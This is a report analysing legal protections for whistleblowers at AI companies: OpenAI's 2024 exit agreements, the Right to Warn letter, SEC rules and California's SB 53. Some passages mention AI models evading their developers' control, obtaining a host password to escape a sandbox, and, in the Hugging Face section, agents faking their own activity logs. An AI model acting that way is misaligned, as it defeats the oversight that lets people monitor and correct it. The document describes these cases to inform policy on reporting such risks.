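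Vested equity means shares, or rights to shares, that an employee has already earned by staying for an agreed period. A company can let her keep them, or sell them, only if she signs the other agreements and abides by them, so breaking those promises could cost her money. To enforce an ordinary nondisparagement promise, the company must sue her and prove the losses her criticism caused, but if her shares depend on the promise, it can withhold them and leave her to sue.

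Forced arbitration sends an employee's disputes with her employer to a private arbitrator instead of a court. She is still free to talk, but if the company fires her for reporting, any logs she would have shown a jury may never enter a public record.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI combined three of these terms in the papers it gave departing staff. The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Its first report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, described a lifelong ban on criticising the company and a nondisclosure clause so broad that admitting it existed would breach it.

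The documents, which Vox published five days later, show how the threat to equity worked. In April 2023, chief executive Sam Altman signed the founding papers of the entity that handled OpenAI's equity. Under those papers, departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A release normally waives the right to sue over past events, but the one OpenAI gave departing employees also contained the lifelong nondisparagement promise. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to find a lawyer, a company representative pushed back. The company told another, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

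Most people signed. After one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the sales that a private company arranges so that staff can turn shares into cash. An employee excluded from them might own millions of dollars on paper and be unable to spend any of it. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion, which gives some indication of what access is worth.

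Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who resigned in 2024, also refused to sign. He risked losing vested equity worth nearly $2 million, according to Tech Policy Press. He had never accepted the secrecy clause, so he could tell reporters about it.

Altman apologised the day after the first Vox report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision that allowed it to. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Both men's signatures are on the documents. They may not have read what they signed, but the terms were unusual, and OpenAI's emails to departing employees treated them as routine.

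On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also removing the clause from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from it, except those with mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Senior employees are more likely to have negotiated a mutual clause and to know about decisions to conceal a hazard.

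The message did not mention tender offers. When Vox asked, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which covers people who join a competitor but not people who criticise OpenAI. In June, after more press coverage, the company told shareholders that current and former staff would have the same sales limits.

There is no evidence that OpenAI ever canceled anyone's units, so Altman's statement may well be accurate on that point. Even so, the threat seems to have kept the exit terms themselves out of the news for about five years.

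### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

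1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. Staff and former staff get an anonymous way, which they can verify, to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They may also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
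4. If other processes have failed, the company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks.

The first principle would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreements. The fourth goes much further and would let employees publicly disclose information covered by a confidentiality agreement. The signatories limited this by saying that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. They did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed, and employees and employers would often disagree about both.

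The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, 12 days after the company promised not to take away anyone's equity. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at one of the companies.

That same month, OpenAI whistleblowers filed complaints with the SEC. The public learned of them in July, when The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* described a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements had:

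- banned disparagement with no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities
- made the terms of the agreements confidential
- made staff give up the cash awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

These allegations go beyond what Vox had reported and concern employment and severance agreements as well as the exit papers. A rule that staff must ask permission before speaking to the government is worse for detecting hazards than a ban on public criticism, because the company learns who is about to report it.

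Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained the letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 to ask how many requests to disclose information to federal authorities OpenAI had received from employees since 2023, and whether it had granted them (Grassley, 2024). He also asked for copies of the revised agreements. OpenAI says it has since corrected its terms, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The Post reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No enforcement action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public.

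### What existing law keeps open

Several American laws limit what confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements can do. The list below covers the main ones for employees of AI companies in California, except SB 53's newer ban on contracts that stop covered employees from reporting.

| Limit | What an employee may still do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (2011) | Contact SEC staff about a possible securities violation | The SEC alone |
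| 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) (2016) | Give a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law | The employee, as a defence |
| California Government Code § 12964.5 (as amended from 2022) | Talk about workplace conduct that she reasonably believes is unlawful | The employee or the state |
| National Labor Relations Act, as applied in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) | Discuss working conditions, unless she is a supervisor or manager | The National Labor Relations Board |
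| Public policy in contract law | Depends on the court | The employee, as a defence |

None of them protects a report of danger as such, which is the same gap the engineer faced under section 1102.5.

SEC Rule 21F-17 is the best-developed limit on these agreements. It forbids "any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, expressly including threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The main exception is for information that lawyers hold about their clients. The rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023, the SEC announced charges against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company whose separation agreements made some departing employees give up whistleblower awards (SEC, 2023). The rule protects people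 who aren't employees, too. The SEC used it against Collectors Coffee, an auction platform for sports memorabilia, over agreements with its investors (Mondaq).

The whistleblowers' complaint against OpenAI had a solid legal basis even though OpenAI was private. The SEC rule behind it would have required OpenAI to let staff tell the SEC that the company had misled investors about its testing, but not to let them tell a biosecurity agency that a model could help someone grow a pathogen.

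The trade-secret immunity applies beyond securities law, and it lets an employee pass on the actual document. Whistleblower Network News reports that the OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers cited it too. Its text gives immunity from liability under trade-secret law, so whether it also blocks a claim for breach of contract is open to argument. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, but an employer that leaves it out loses only the ability to recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal trade-secret statute. The immunity may also fail to spare an employee a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but the court refused to dismiss the case at the start because he had not yet proved the facts his defence needed.

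California's § 12964.5 began as a response to sexual harassment settlements, and the legislature widened it in 2021 to cover any workplace conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to think unlawful. A separation agreement that restricts talk about workplace conditions must state that the employee may still discuss such conduct. The employer must also tell the departing employee that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have just met that minimum. Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. Section 1102.5 also bans company rules that prevent employees from making the reports it covers.

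In *McLaren Macomb*, the labour board ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered 11 workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. The board held that merely offering such terms was illegal because they could discourage employees from acting together over pay and conditions. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning, and in 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had read the decision broadly. AI engineers could use the ruling to talk about excessive hours before a launch or about retaliation, but a warning that the product may endanger the public is much harder to describe as a complaint about working conditions.

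Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract when the public interest against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying firm had promised to keep its findings about an oil well confidential. It discovered that the well ran under a neighbour's land and told the neighbour. The well's owners sued for breach of contract and lost, because enforcing the promise would have helped hide a possible crime. Of the five limits, only this one might cover a grave danger that breaks no law, but a court would have to go further than *Lachman* did. Courts also consider how much material an employee took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files. The appeals court held her liable for breaching her confidentiality agreement and said that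 any exception would require her to justify taking those documents, which would be easier for an engineer who copied one relevant log than for one who copied a whole server.

### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

The OpenAI clause had a legal weakness. Under ordinary contract law, a company can't enforce a new promise if it gives only what it already owes in return, and employees have already earned their vested equity. OpenAI could have answered that its founding documents had always made the equity conditional on a release. But a departing employee who expects to give up legal claims would not expect to promise never to criticize the company, and a court might well have struck out that part.

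An employee with $2 million in shares at stake may still decide not to test whether the clause is enforceable. Suppose her lawyer thinks there is only a 10% chance that a court would uphold it. Her expected loss from speaking is then $200,000 in shares. If she also spends $150,000 on legal fees, which each side usually pays for itself in the United States, the total is $350,000, more than the $240,000 that only one employee in 100 was willing to give up in the earlier example. If the shares are most of her savings, a small chance of losing them all will worry her more than the expected loss suggests. She could ask a court to declare the clause void before she speaks, but that would reveal to the company that she has something to say.

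Bullock and Arnold argue that nondisclosure agreements can discourage whistleblowers through the threat of a suit, even one that would fail. They add that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its terms did not change the law, so other developers could still propose similar ones. A former OpenAI employee who relies on the written promise to speak out would probably have a good defence, since courts dislike letting a company break a promise that someone has acted on. A new hire at a company that has made no such promise would not have that defence.

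The problem is worse if nobody may mention the clause, because a departing employee then can't learn that others refused to sign and that the company backed down. She may not even know that her colleagues faced the same demand.

One solution is to punish a company for writing the clause even if it never enforces it, as the SEC does under Rule 21F-17. In May 2026, the SEC announced a settlement with the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements had required 148 departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. The SEC treated this term as a violation, although Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) notes that the agency knew of no case in which the company had enforced the term or the term had stopped a particular report.

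The penalty was $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 offending agreements would pay $1 million, half of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. Some fines have been far larger, such as the $18 million J.P. Morgan paid in January 2024 over confidentiality terms for its clients. But Foot Locker's settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025. According to Practical Law's *Expert Q&A*, only the SEC can bring a case under the rule, so employees can't enforce it themselves if the agency doesn't.

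### What developers need to keep secret

Some of what AI employees know should stay confidential, for the public's sake as well as the company's. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and no court order will recover every copy. If an engineer publishes a security flaw before the company has fixed it, attackers can use it. If testers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, publishing the prompt as proof would enable the harm they are warning about. Companies also have a commercial interest in protecting methods that cost a great deal to develop. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a whistleblower law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor without penalty.

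These are reasons to protect particular kinds of information, but most confidentiality agreements cover far more. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the open letter, distinguishes trade secrets from the wider category of confidential information. He defines trade secrets as details of how systems work that would help another organisation to copy them. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. For example, the fact that a company skipped a planned test would be confidential, but a competitor would gain little from knowing it. His distinction leaves out information that is dangerous but not commercially valuable, such as the pathogen prompt.

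None of this justifies a nondisparagement clause, which covers opinions and public facts. Employers argue instead that a company often can't answer a former employee's accusations without revealing personal details or weakening its position in court, so it pays her not to criticize it. That exchange is fair when the payment is extra severance that she can turn down, but much less fair when it is her own vested equity. The argument also doesn't explain why the clause itself should be secret.

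A carve-out, or written exception to the agreement, can let employees report hazards to the authorities while still barring them from publishing technical details online. Many agreements include only a statement that they do not limit rights under whistleblower law. This does not protect the engineer, because she has no such rights in her case. A useful carve-out would expressly allow her to report a suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to named agencies, with the documents needed to support her report and without telling the company first.

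An agreement's other terms must not undermine its exception for reporting to agencies. Monolith's agreements expressly allowed departing employees to file claims with agencies, but also required them to give up any whistleblower award. Davis Polk reports that the company paid $225,000 because of that requirement.

With a carve-out like this, the engineer could tell an agency that the model had obtained the host machine's password and that the machine was online. She would not need to hand over the model's weights, and she could withhold the exact method until an official with suitable security asked for it. Some risk would remain, because agencies leak information and hackers break into them.

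It is harder to decide whether the exception should extend to the press. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, supported California's SB 1047, which Newsom later vetoed, partly because it protected only disclosures to government officials and let developers redact sensitive material from published safety plans. They called this a careful balance. Yet both had signed the open letter in June, which kept public disclosure as a last resort. The two positions are compatible if officials act on what they receive. If they don't, an employee who is allowed to speak only to agencies will have reported the risk to no effect. The case for letting her go public is strong for criticism and non-technical facts, but very weak for weights, working exploits and pathogen instructions, which the public doesn't need in order to understand the warning.

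### What developers promise now

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that Anthropic had also included nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June and had never tied them to vested equity. He described some earlier agreements as "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. A former employee replied that their agreement had explicitly forbidden this.

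In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, Anthropic commits not to use nondisparagement terms in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and to let anyone who signs such a clause disclose that it exists. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only developer in its index to have published its internal policy on raising concerns in full, and that OpenAI had done so after the press exposed its exit terms.

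These promises mostly concern criticism, and at Anthropic at least, people now criticise openly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 with a post saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would vest. Fortune (2026) found two current Anthropic employees who publicly confirmed some of what he said, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. But Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was giving an opinion about where the industry is heading and needed no confidential document to support it.

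An employee who does need one is still bound by a confidentiality agreement. Ending its nondisparagement clauses did not stop OpenAI from accusing three safety researchers of mishandling confidential information when it dismissed them that autumn.

The leverage that equity gives a company over its staff is also changing. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Anthropic has gone public. The Sarbanes-Oxley protections for employees of listed companies now cover its staff. They can also sell vested shares on the stock market, subject to the usual waiting periods and insider-trading rules, so exclusion from a tender offer is no longer much of a threat. Palazzolo notes in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that Anthropic went public before OpenAI, whose staff still rely on company-arranged sales.

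## California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California law has protected some AI employees who report a grave danger, even if nobody has broken the law. The protection comes from SB 53, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), adds to three California codes. The Government Code section only concerns plans for a public computing cluster. The Business and Professions Code now lists what developers of the largest models must publish and report, and Labor Code §§ 1107 to 1107.2 protect whistleblowers. The publishing and reporting duties also matter to whistleblowers, because breaching one is a violation of law that employees can report.

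### Which companies count

A company is a frontier developer once it has begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer, with extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The Act does not require companies to register, so outsiders have to work out which ones it covers. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as large. That count is probably too low now. It relied on public information about computing power, which is incomplete because companies often don't disclose how much they use, and developers have released much stronger models since. Anthropic and Google easily pass the revenue test,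 so their status depends on computing power alone. xAI may also count as large, because the test includes the revenue of companies under common control and Elon Musk also controls SpaceX.

An engineer who doesn't know how much computing power her employer has used can't be sure that the Act protects her. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions and consider whether outsiders can check who meets them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the Act, lists which companies the Act should cover among the decisions California still has to make.

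### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The new protection is for reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The first phrase is the federal danger standard with its adjectives reversed. The second narrows it a great deal. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

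- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can already find elsewhere in similar form. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model's contribution was not material. Under § 1107.2, a fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion. This clause only affects what counts as property damage, although the San Francisco Public Press, in a December 2025 investigation of the Act's whistleblower provisions, took it to limit what a whistleblower could sue for.

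An accident that would probably kill 20 people is too small to meet this standard, though it could meet the ordinary danger standard. An accident that would kill 5,000 people meets the size threshold even if it has only a 1% chance of happening, but the employee would still have to show that the danger is specific and substantial.

The Act's Labor Code provisions are broader than the rest of the Act in that they cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), including those below the 10^26-operation threshold.

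### Covered employees

Only a covered employee may use this protection. The Act defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Section 1107 lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death, bodily injury or property loss.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
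3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

LawAI says a court could read "responsible for" broadly or narrowly. A broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, since they help keep the weights from being stolen, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording favours a fairly broad reading, but an employee deciding whether to report can't rely on that before a court has ruled.

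The four incidents determine who is a covered employee and what a company must report to the state. What a covered employee may report depends on catastrophic risk, which by definition concerns harm that may still happen. The Public Press confused these two uses of the definitions when it reported that employees have protection only after someone has been hurt, except when they predict a catastrophe.

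### Recipients and silencing contracts

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include the press. She may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. Other parts of the Act suggest it means California's, since they require the Attorney General to send the state legislature a yearly summary of covered employees' reports. Whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" is less clear, because the Act does not define that term.

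Companies may not use a rule, policy or contract to prevent these reports, or enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a report under § 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. The 2024 complaint to the SEC alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving federal authorities such information. If OpenAI required this of covered employees today, it would be breaking California law. But SB 53 would still allow a clause that only forbids public criticism. It is less clear whether the section applies to an agreement that a company offers after someone's last day of work, because it protects covered employees and doesn't mention former ones.

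Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about these rights. It can keep a notice posted at work, give an equivalent one to new covered employees and send it periodically to those who work remotely, or it can send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it. The second option requires the company to decide which employees it considers covered. An engineer who receives the yearly notice therefore has some evidence that she is covered, although a court would not have to accept the company's view.

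### The anonymous internal process

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report.

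This could have helped with OpenAI's message board, where, according to OpenAI, the warnings in June did not reach the leaders who needed them. An on-call engineer who disagreed with the decision to let the run continue could have filed a report if she believed in good faith that the problem met the Act's high threshold. But a quarterly report to directors is too slow for a problem that turned into a break-in within about two weeks, and the Act sets no deadline for the company to act on a report.

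Anonymity also offers less protection than it seems to. A warning about one set of logs can come only from the few people who have read them, and LawAI notes that nothing expressly bars a company from trying to find out who sent it.

### Remedies

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court may award attorney's fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the Act makes the case harder for the employer to defend.

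A covered employee can ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop a dismissal or reverse it while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. For someone in Teresa Chambers's position, this could mean returning to work within weeks or months instead of after seven years.

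Luskin criticises the Act because it doesn't mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, sets no time limit for bringing a claim, and still allows forced arbitration. Courts may fill some of these gaps, since the Act preserves remedies under other state laws. These may include the tort of dismissal against public policy, which Luskin thinks already gives AI employees significant rights. In 2024, the San Francisco engineer had no statute or regulation on which to base such a claim, but she could now cite SB 53. The company would answer that the legislature deliberately gave only covered employees protection for reporting danger.

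### Company duties and the violations they create

The Act leaves § 1102.5 in place, so any employee is protected when reporting a breach of law, including a breach of SB 53 itself. Only covered employees are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of law.

How much the first tier is worth depends on what the law requires of companies. SB 53 created these duties:

| Duty | Which developers | A breach that an employee might report |
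|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large | Managers skipped a test that the framework promises |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model | All, with risk assessments from large ones only | The summary left out a bad result |
| Send the state Office of Emergency Services summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large | The company never sent an assessment |
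| Report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it | All | The deadline passed without a report |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | All | Managers waited until Monday |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All; large ones also about following their framework | The company announced that a model was safe after tests had shown otherwise |

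The framework must describe, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards before release, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risk that models used internally will evade oversight. A large developer now breaks the law if it releases a model without following a written protocol that is part of its framework. Bommasani and colleagues could still call such a release legal when they wrote.

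Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation of these duties, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so a small company that hides an incident breaks the law without facing that fine. Its employees still have the same protection for reporting the incident.

Bullock and Arnold's objection to tying protection to company policy applies here, since a company can limit what counts as a violation by promising little in its framework. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover certain topics but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The ban on misleading statements is harder to weaken this way because it applies whatever the company has promised. It exempts statements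 that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute over a framework came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the extra safeguards its framework requires at that risk level. Those safeguards are meant to keep models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

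OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that neither its tests nor its internal experts had found such autonomy in this model. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", and has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

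If an OpenAI engineer had known that the safeguards were missing and had written to the Attorney General the day after the release, she would not have needed to be a covered employee, because she would have been reporting a breach of law. Under § 1102.5, she would have needed only reasonable cause to believe that the framework required the safeguards, even if she was wrong. OpenAI's admission that the text was ambiguous would help her show that her belief was reasonable.

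Outsiders could compare the framework with OpenAI's published safety report, as the Midas Project did, but they had no way to check the autonomy tests. If the engineer had seen test results that contradicted the company's public account, she could also have reported a misleading statement, giving the Attorney General evidence that no outside watchdog could supply. OpenAI might defend such a statement as reasonable and made in good faith, but the Act has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

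The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty has become public, so nobody knows whether a court would accept OpenAI's reading.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

The incident rules did not cover the kind of event that many people expected them to. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". The break-in did not kill or injure anyone, so it was not the third kind of incident on the list, and nothing suggests that it caused $1 billion in damage.

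The fourth kind, deception by a model, requires no injury. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes the gap to the exclusion for evaluations, but that may read the exclusion too broadly. The exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking. According to Mission Local, outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring. OpenAI could still answer that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the state's position suggests officials would agree.

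An employee who told the Attorney General in July that OpenAI was failing to report a critical safety incident would have had a reasonable argument. Someone who makes the same argument about a similar incident now will have to explain why she didn't believe state officials. If the incident isn't reportable, she has to identify another breach, such as a public statement that the incident makes misleading. A company that says nothing about the incident may not have broken any rule.

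The 24-hour rule has a similar limit. LawAI points out that the first three kinds of incident, unlike deception, require harm that has already happened, so for those three, a company usually has to give urgent notice only when more harm is about to follow.

### A researcher, a product engineer and a contractor

Suppose three people at a large frontier developer in California see that a model the company plans to release next month gives detailed, accurate help with growing and spreading a dangerous pathogen, including steps that are hard to find elsewhere. No law forbids releasing it.

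A safety researcher might find, a month before a model's release, that it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. If her job is to test for this, she is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. The statute lists this kind of help, and one release of a pathogen could plausibly hurt more than 50 people. She can take her results to the Attorney General before the model comes out. The company might argue that the danger isn't specific because it still has a month to add safeguards, so her report would be stronger if it said that managers had seen the results and refused to change the release date. SB 53 does not protect her if she gives the results to a newspaper instead.

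The second is a product engineer who builds the chat window and found the answers in a log. Her job doesn't involve safety incidents, so on most readings she isn't covered, and she could lose it for reporting the danger alone. She needs to find a breach of law to report. If the company promised in its framework not to release models with this capability until certain safeguards are in place, she can report a breach once it releases the model without them, but until then the breach is only planned. If the company has told the public that it found nothing of the kind in its tests, she can report a misleading statement immediately, and she may report to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. If the company has said nothing and its framework is vague, she is in the same position as the San Francisco engineer in 2024.

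The product engineer could show the log to the safety researcher, who may report it. That would get the information to the state, but the engineer has no clear protection for passing it on unless she reasonably believes it reveals a violation.

The third is a contractor who tests models for the company. He may know more about the hazard than the product engineer does, but SB 53 protects only employees. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could ask a court to treat him as an employee. If a labor contractor supplies him to the developer, § 1102.5 may cover him when he reports a violation. Otherwise, the company can end his contract. He could report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must accept such reports from the public, but the Act would not stop the company from ending his contract in response.

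The San Francisco engineer would be better protected in 2026, though not as well as the safety researcher. Testing sandboxes probably makes her a covered employee, and evading a developer's control is on the list. But she would also need reasonable cause to believe that an escape could kill or injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. A log of the model obtaining a password isn't enough to establish that, so she would also need evidence of what the model could do after escaping, such as its scores on tests of attacking power grids or hospitals.

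### How the bill became narrower

Early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes, replaced dozens of lines and restricted who could report and what about. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, among them:

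- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
- limiting several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm
- exempting false statements made reasonably and in good faith
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- dropping independent audits, which were to start in 2030
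- keeping assessments of internally used models confidential.

At least one change broadened the bill. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a threshold of more than 100 deaths, twice the final number.

It isn't clear who asked for which amendment. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that, according to Encode, the governor's office helped shape the final text. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and he argued that if too many people have whistleblower protection, more of them will use it unfairly.

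Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but excluding contractors is a crude way to deal with it. The Act permits reports only to officials and people inside the company, so a contractor who reported under it would not be giving secrets to a competitor. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, are also more likely than most employees to see a real hazard. The bill was meant to carry out a report by Bommasani and colleagues, which had suggested that protecting contractors and other third parties could improve accountability.

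### Criticisms, and the case for a partial success

Critics have objected most to the 50-person threshold, which some of them overlook covers serious injuries as well as deaths. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not count even if the company were ignoring it. The threshold also requires an employee to estimate how many people a future disaster would harm. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe her estimate, but she may have to defend it in court against an employer with far more data. Luskin expects companies to fight over every term in the definition.

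The single-incident rule excludes some larger harms. If a model helped 30 separate poisoners kill five people each, 150 people would die, three times the threshold, but no single incident would come close to it. The risk would qualify if the model helped one attacker kill 51 people in one attack. The rule makes some sense for deciding when to call in the emergency services, but it is hard to defend for deciding whether a company may fire an employee who speaks up about a risk.

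LawAI also found that the anonymous process is open to some employees whom the Act doesn't protect from retaliation. An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected only if she also has reasonable cause. An employee who suspects a danger but has little evidence could therefore file a report, as the company's notice invites her to, and have no claim under the Act if her manager guesses who she is and fires her. The legislature could fix this by protecting everyone who is entitled to use the process.

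The penalties are also uneven. A large developer that fails to publish a document can owe $1 million, but LawAI puts the fine for retaliating against the employee who reports the failure at no more than $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. In some cases a company might dispute even that fine, because it is the penalty for violating § 1102.5, which doesn't cover reports of danger alone. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat. If she could recover $2 million in lost unvested shares, the company would owe her 200 times the maximum fine. The lack of a damages provision in the Act is therefore more worrying than the low fine.

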